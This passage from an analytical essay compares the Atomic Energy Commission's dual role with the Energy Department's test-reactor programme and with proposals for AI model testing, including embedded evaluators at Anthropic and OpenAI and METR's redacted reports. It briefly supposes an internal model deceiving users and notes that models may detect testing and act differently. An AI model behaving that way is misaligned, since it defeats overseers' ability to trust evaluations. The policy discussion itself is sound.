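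The programme tests a boundary that Congress drew in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which gave the NRC authority over new demonstration reactors run to show that a design is fit for commercial use. The department's authority is therefore clearest for reactors used only for research, but the companies plainly hope to sell theirs.

Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was the first reactor to start, at the Idaho laboratory in early June 2026. A fourth, built by Aalo Atomics, started on the morning of the 4 July deadline, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). The department beat a target that many experts had doubted it would meet. By August, Oklo had started another reactor in Texas.

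The early starts provide less evidence about safety because Antares and Aalo announced "zero-power" tests, in which the chain reaction sustains itself but gives off almost no heat. The laboratory's director, John Wagner, wrote of Antares, "This is not electricity generation" (quoted in Patel, 2026, *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*). A reactor at zero power makes very few fission products, so it needs little or no cooling after shutdown. The harder safety questions arise when a reactor runs at high power for a long time.

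### Rules that companies saw first

To meet the deadline, the department rewrote its internal safety orders in the autumn and winter of 2025. It must publish proposed changes to federal regulations and invite comments, but it can change its own orders without doing either. It had always posted the orders in a public database, but this time it shared them with the companies and not the public. NPR obtained more than a dozen of them, and Brumfiel described them on 28 January 2026.

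The department had removed over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the originals. It condensed seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, into one 23-page order. The new versions left out ALARA and the requirement for a named engineer to take charge of each critical safety system. The department also replaced an older order's prohibition on most discharges of radioactive material into public sewers with a statement that companies "should" avoid them.

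Some critics accepted part of the case for change. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, agreed that ALARA was worth reconsidering because some officials had applied it beyond what was reasonable. She called other changes a clear loosening that the public should have been able to discuss. Hanson doubted that the cuts would save time, since the detailed rules had told contractors how to comply. He also said that relaxing standards in secret was a poor way to win public trust.

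The department said that it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" and that the rules still required safety and security. The copies NPR saw were marked "Approved" and had no draft marking. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that about a month after the first story, the department told NPR, in reply to a freedom-of-information request, that it had posted the orders online.

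The orders were unpublished, like the Brookhaven drafts of 1965, and in both cases the industry read the papers before the public did. Nothing in NPR's reports suggests that the department classified the orders or denied having them. It had told industry executives in June 2025 that it would rewrite them, and it released them within weeks of NPR's first report, whereas the AEC withheld its drafts for eight years. In one respect the secrecy of 2025 was more serious, because the orders were rules that reviewers were already applying to real reactors.

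A second change affects accident studies more directly. In February 2026, the department excluded the new test reactors from review under the National Environmental Policy Act. According to NPR (2026), such a review typically required a written, public assessment of the possible effects of a nuclear accident. The reactors are far smaller than the one Brookhaven studied, so their worst accidents should be much milder, but people living nearby may no longer get an official estimate that they can check.

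### How much of the AEC has returned

The table compares the arrangements. Congress had given the AEC's commissioners the same protection from dismissal that it later gave the NRC's.

| | AEC, 1954 to 1974 | NRC in 1975 | NRC in late 2026 | Department of Energy, for its test reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty towards nuclear power | Encourage it | None | Enable its safe use | Develop it |
| Runs a reactor development programme | Yes | No | No | Yes |
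| Decides whether the reactors are safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the president dismiss its heads at will? | No | No | Probably | Yes |

The Department of Energy has almost completely recreated the AEC's combination of roles for its test reactors. It selected the projects, supplied fuel for at least one of them, worked to a presidential deadline and judged their safety. The AEC at least had to hold public hearings and publish the ACRS's letters when it licensed a company's power reactor. But the test reactor programme covers 11 designs, and a company that wants to sell electricity from an ordinary commercial plant still needs an NRC licence.

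The NRC has moved only partly towards the AEC's dual role as promoter and regulator. It has no reactor programme of its own to protect, and the legal test for a licence has not changed. It has lost more independence from the White House than from the industry. President Trump, who set the target of 400 gigawatts, can probably dismiss any commissioner, and the NRC must send him its draft rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September 2026 that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the agency. Nieh rejected this. He told Murphy that the NRC follows general policy like any other executive agency, but that "we make and we own our regulatory decisions".

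An agency can follow a president's general policy and still judge each plant honestly, and voters can fairly claim a say in how much nuclear power the country builds. The AEC could also say no to a particular reactor, as its staff did at Bodega Head. Its problems lay mostly in less visible choices about rules, research and publication, and Executive Order 14300 covers those same kinds of choices.

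A rule that the NRC finalised in October 2026 lets companies support a commercial application with analyses and test data from reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department. Trump had wanted the NRC to consider only new risks, not those the other departments had already addressed. The final rule is more cautious. Applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and point out any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026). But NRC reviewers will be assessing evidence that companies produced under the Department of Energy's shortened orders, and that some of their colleagues on loan have already helped to approve.

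## The Commission as a precedent for AI oversight, 2023 to 2026

The Department of Energy now promotes test reactors and judges their safety, and it may acquire similar roles in artificial intelligence (AI). It is developing AI for scientific research, and two senators want it to decide whether companies' most advanced AI systems are safe enough to release. People arguing about AI have cited nuclear institutions since 2023, but they disagree about which ones to copy.

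### Nuclear precedents in the AI debate

An early comparison was with the International Atomic Energy Agency rather than the AEC. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the agency's creation was a precedent for regulating technology. The agency inspects nuclear material to check that governments are not diverting it to weapons, but its founding statute also gives it the job of spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy. An AI agency modeled closely on it would therefore both promote and police the technology.

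A 2025 essay in The National Interest, a foreign policy magazine, uses the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as a model. It argues that a country facing a rival great power and a disruptive technology needs a "centralized, clear regulatory environment" that encourages commercial development. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was also the main reason for hurry in 1954. The essay recommends encouraging industry, as the Act did, but critics later blamed that instruction for the AEC's conflict of interest, because the agency also had to restrain the industry.

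Others use "the Atomic Energy Commission model" to mean public ownership. According to the website OODA Loop, an expert has proposed that the federal government own the infrastructure for AI and private companies operate it. OODA Loop opposes the idea and prefers "unfettered experimentation". The proposal is closer to the AEC of 1946, which owned the laboratories and hired contractors to run them, than to the AEC after 1954, which licensed private reactors.

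The Spectator Australia contrasts the AEC with the regulation of electricity. No single agency regulates every use of electricity; building codes cover wiring and product rules cover toasters. Under the same approach to AI, medical regulators would oversee medical software and transport regulators would oversee self-driving cars. This would avoid the AEC's conflict by creating no central agency, but it might leave nobody responsible for testing a general-purpose AI model before people put it to thousands of uses.

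The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* instead connects AI to nuclear regulation through the large amount of electricity that AI data centres need. The institute objects that President Trump told the nuclear regulator to consult the Defense and Energy Departments about radiation limits. It says both departments have an incentive to speed the adoption of AI and lack relevant experience. The point about incentives is reasonable, but the Energy Department has set radiation rules for its own laboratories for decades, so the claim about experience is weak in its case.

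### The Department of Energy as builder and examiner

In July 2024 Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski proposed giving the Department of Energy both roles. Their bill would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years to develop AI models, data and computing facilities, and required the department to evaluate the risks of AI, according to the entry *Department of Energy AI Act* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. AGORA lists the bill as defunct.

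The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, bases its case for the department on expertise and security. The department's 17 national laboratories, including Brookhaven, employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and its nuclear weapons programme has computers for classified work. Under the bill, the department could have had to report that a model it had developed was dangerous.

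The Department of Energy took on a large development role anyway. On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order that launched the Genesis Mission and told the energy secretary to connect the department's supercomputers and scientific data to train AI for research. The next month, the department announced agreements to work on the mission with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

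Two months before the order, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed that the same department examine private companies' models. Their bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require the energy secretary to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers could not release an advanced model in interstate or foreign commerce until it met the programme's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists code, training data and model weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers) among the material they would also have to hand over.

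The department would have 90 days to start the programme, and a company that refused to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. S. 2938 was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill-tracking site LegisLetter still showed no further action in June 2026.

This design would avoid one weakness of the AEC, whose regulatory staff had to rely on the development division for experiments. The Energy Department's examiners could demand the models and test them in the department's own laboratories. But the department would also judge companies that were helping it with the Genesis Mission, and an unfavourable finding could delay a model it wanted to use.

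That comparison with the AEC is an inference, and the conflict would be milder than the one the 1954 Act created. The Genesis Mission is for scientific research, and the bill would not give the department a duty to encourage companies to sell AI. Congress could reduce the conflict further by giving the examiners their own research budget, as it did for the NRC in 1974, or by putting them in another department.

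### A government project and a voluntary tester

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. It asked for long-term government contracts with AI and computing companies and for high priority in defence supply. It did not name a body to judge whether the resulting systems were safe. Such a project would resemble the AEC before 1954, when it judged the safety of only its own reactors.

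The government already has a body outside the Energy Department that tests AI models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It told the centre to test models, under voluntary agreements with companies, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also told the centre to guard American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

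CAISI does not develop AI, so it has no models of its own to protect. But the Commerce Department gave it a promotional duty as well as testing work, and foreign regulators could cite a harsh finding about an American model. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. Publishing that result required much less independence than publishing a similar finding about an American model would have.

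*GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, in the newsletter Transformer, criticised how the government tests models and reported that Chris Fall would be the centre's new director.

The table compares these designs with the AEC. The entries on publication are partly inferences from who would hold the results.

| Design | Who builds | Who tests | Who decides whether to publish bad results | Who can compel disclosure |
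|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC in 1965 | Companies, with AEC support | The AEC and its contractors | The five commissioners | The Joint Committee |
| Government project proposed in 2024 | Companies under government contract | Nobody named | The government | Congress |
| Manchin and Murkowski's bill (defunct) | The Energy Department | The Energy Department | The Energy Department | Congress |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (in committee in June 2026) | Companies | The Energy Department | The Energy Department | The Energy Department, from companies |
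| CAISI | Companies | CAISI, if companies agree | CAISI, within its agreements | Nobody, through CAISI |

### What outside evaluators may publish

AI companies have meanwhile given outsiders access by contract. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

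The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets.

Two days later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees would work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto METR's reports. It can, however, require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

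On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The detailed terms differ by evaluator. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the terms Mowshowitz quotes and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

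| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, for six staff | Limited to agreed subjects, for six staff over four months | Limited to agreed subjects, for six weeks |
| What the company may have removed | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
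| What the evaluator may say about it | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How the redactions affect its conclusions | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Other limits on publication | No company veto | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

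Anthropic's terms allow more access than OpenAI's. Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is better in one respect, since it explicitly prohibits redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable.

The limit on Transluce is the most restrictive. If its staff found that an unreleased model in use inside OpenAI was deceiving its users, they could include the finding in their full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but they could not publish it. In 1965 the AEC similarly agreed with one member of Congress, Chet Holifield, on what it would say publicly about the Brookhaven update. This comparison is an inference, and it has limits, because the OpenAI committee is supposed to receive the complete findings,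 whereas Holifield may never have seen the damage estimate.

The contracts do not give the evaluators or the public a right to compel disclosure. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Safety reporting laws in some American states and the European Union apply separately.

### The first redactions

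Anthropic's terms were tested on 5 November 2026, when METR published two reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential material that competitors could use to speed up their own work.

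METR's readers were partly in the position of Congress in June 1965, when Glenn Seaborg sent it conclusions about reactor accidents without Brookhaven's drafts. This comparison is also an inference. The main difference is that METR could tell readers that evidence was missing, and it listed the important items it could and could not discuss. The AEC's 1965 reply to David Pesonen hid even the existence of the drafts.

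METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows the value of letting an outsider read the private version of a public document. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold it had set as an early warning.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic's public report of August described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

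The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but left out the uncertainty. Seaborg's 1965 letter had the same fault. But METR's readers learned of the omission within about three months, compared with eight years for the Brookhaven update.

### How close the tester should be to the builder

Supporters of combining the roles can still argue, as in 1954, that experts are too scarce for two organisations. Devanney, who defends the AEC's dual role, points out that its plants of the late 1960s made some of the cheapest electricity ever and says that they harmed no member of the public. An agency responsible for benefits as well as risks will notice the benefits lost through delay. But by 1974 the AEC's plants had run for too few years for a clean record to prove much about their safety.

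Access is a stronger argument. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises the older practice of giving outsiders a finished model shortly before release. By then a company may have used the model internally for months, and an outsider cannot judge the procedures that were supposed to control it. Apollo says testing this late could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

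This is a case for having AI testers work inside the company, but not for letting the developer judge its own systems. Bank supervisors work in banks' offices but are not employed by the banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission got similar access in 1974, when Congress let it commission research from laboratories owned by the Energy Research and Development Administration. A separate AI tester could use the Energy Department's laboratories in the same way, as long as the department could not cut the tester's budget.

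The security argument also gives only limited support for having one organisation both build and test a model. A tester who handles stolen-password tools or instructions for making a pathogen needs secure computers and a security clearance, but does not need to belong to the organisation that built the model. Combining the two roles would let the same officials decide whether a test result was dangerous to publish or only embarrassing.

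Formal separation does not guarantee independence, as the NRC's history also shows. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

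Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms. METR's November reports are evidence against part of the charge, because METR disagreed with the company in public and disclosed the redactions, but they do not resolve the point about authority. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it for money or operations. Those criteria would not exclude friendships, and an evaluator who uses company equipment and sees what the company agrees to show is bound to depend on it to some extent.

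In OpenAI's pilot, Transluce similarly depends on OpenAI. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for the computing, approves the staff and controls access. Milton Shaw's division likewise controlled the experiments that the AEC's regulators needed. This parallel is an inference. Transluce also has one advantage over the AEC's staff, whose complaints about research stayed inside the agency.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give them too few resources or ignore them when making decisions. In 1956, the commissioners similarly issued a permit for the Fermi reactor against the ACRS's advice. An evaluator under contract cannot stop a company from releasing a model, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the government that power.

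### Findings that could help an attacker

The AEC analogy is weakest on the reasons for secrecy. The commissioners withheld Brookhaven's estimates mainly because opponents of nuclear power would have used them as arguments. Nobody could have used the figure of $17 billion in damage to cause a meltdown. But a test of an AI model can produce something an attacker could use the same day, such as a request that defeats the model's safeguards or a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. Anthropic gives this as one reason for not publishing everything, along with commercial sensitivity.

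The AEC also had findings that were dangerous to publish in full. Its internal study described how poorly companies protected plutonium, and publishing the locations of weak fences would have been reckless because thieves could have used them. But the AEC could have told Congress and the public that protection was inadequate without giving the locations. Similarly, an AI company can often disclose that a safeguard failed, how serious the failure was and whether it has been fixed, without publishing the request that caused it.

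Anthropic's stated reason for its November redactions is harder to assess. Information that speeds up other developers may be a safety hazard, if faster competition leaves less time for testing, but it is also a trade secret that protects Anthropic's lead. Deleting it serves both purposes, and readers cannot tell which mattered more. Historians could eventually work out why the AEC withheld its study because the agency's letters and minutes became public records.

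The Freedom of Information Act, which Myron Cherry used to get the Brookhaven papers, applies to federal agencies but not to private companies. If Anthropic or OpenAI commissioned a worst-case study and withheld it, an outsider could not use the Act to obtain it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, some of that evidence would go to the Energy Department and become subject to the Act, although the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

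AI also makes it harder to estimate how often things will go wrong. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that the Energy Department's programme would collect data on the likelihood of harmful incidents, the figure the AEC lacked in 1965. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a dangerous failure, then by the same rule of three that gave the AEC its one in 500, its chance of failure is probably below one in 1,000 per use. At a million uses a day, that would still allow up to 1,000 failures daily.

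Even this limit holds only if the model behaves in real use as it did in the tests. Unlike a reactor, a model may detect that it is being tested and act differently, which Apollo lists as "evaluation awareness" among the limitations of testing finished models. Companies also replace their models within months, so one model's record is an uncertain guide to the next.
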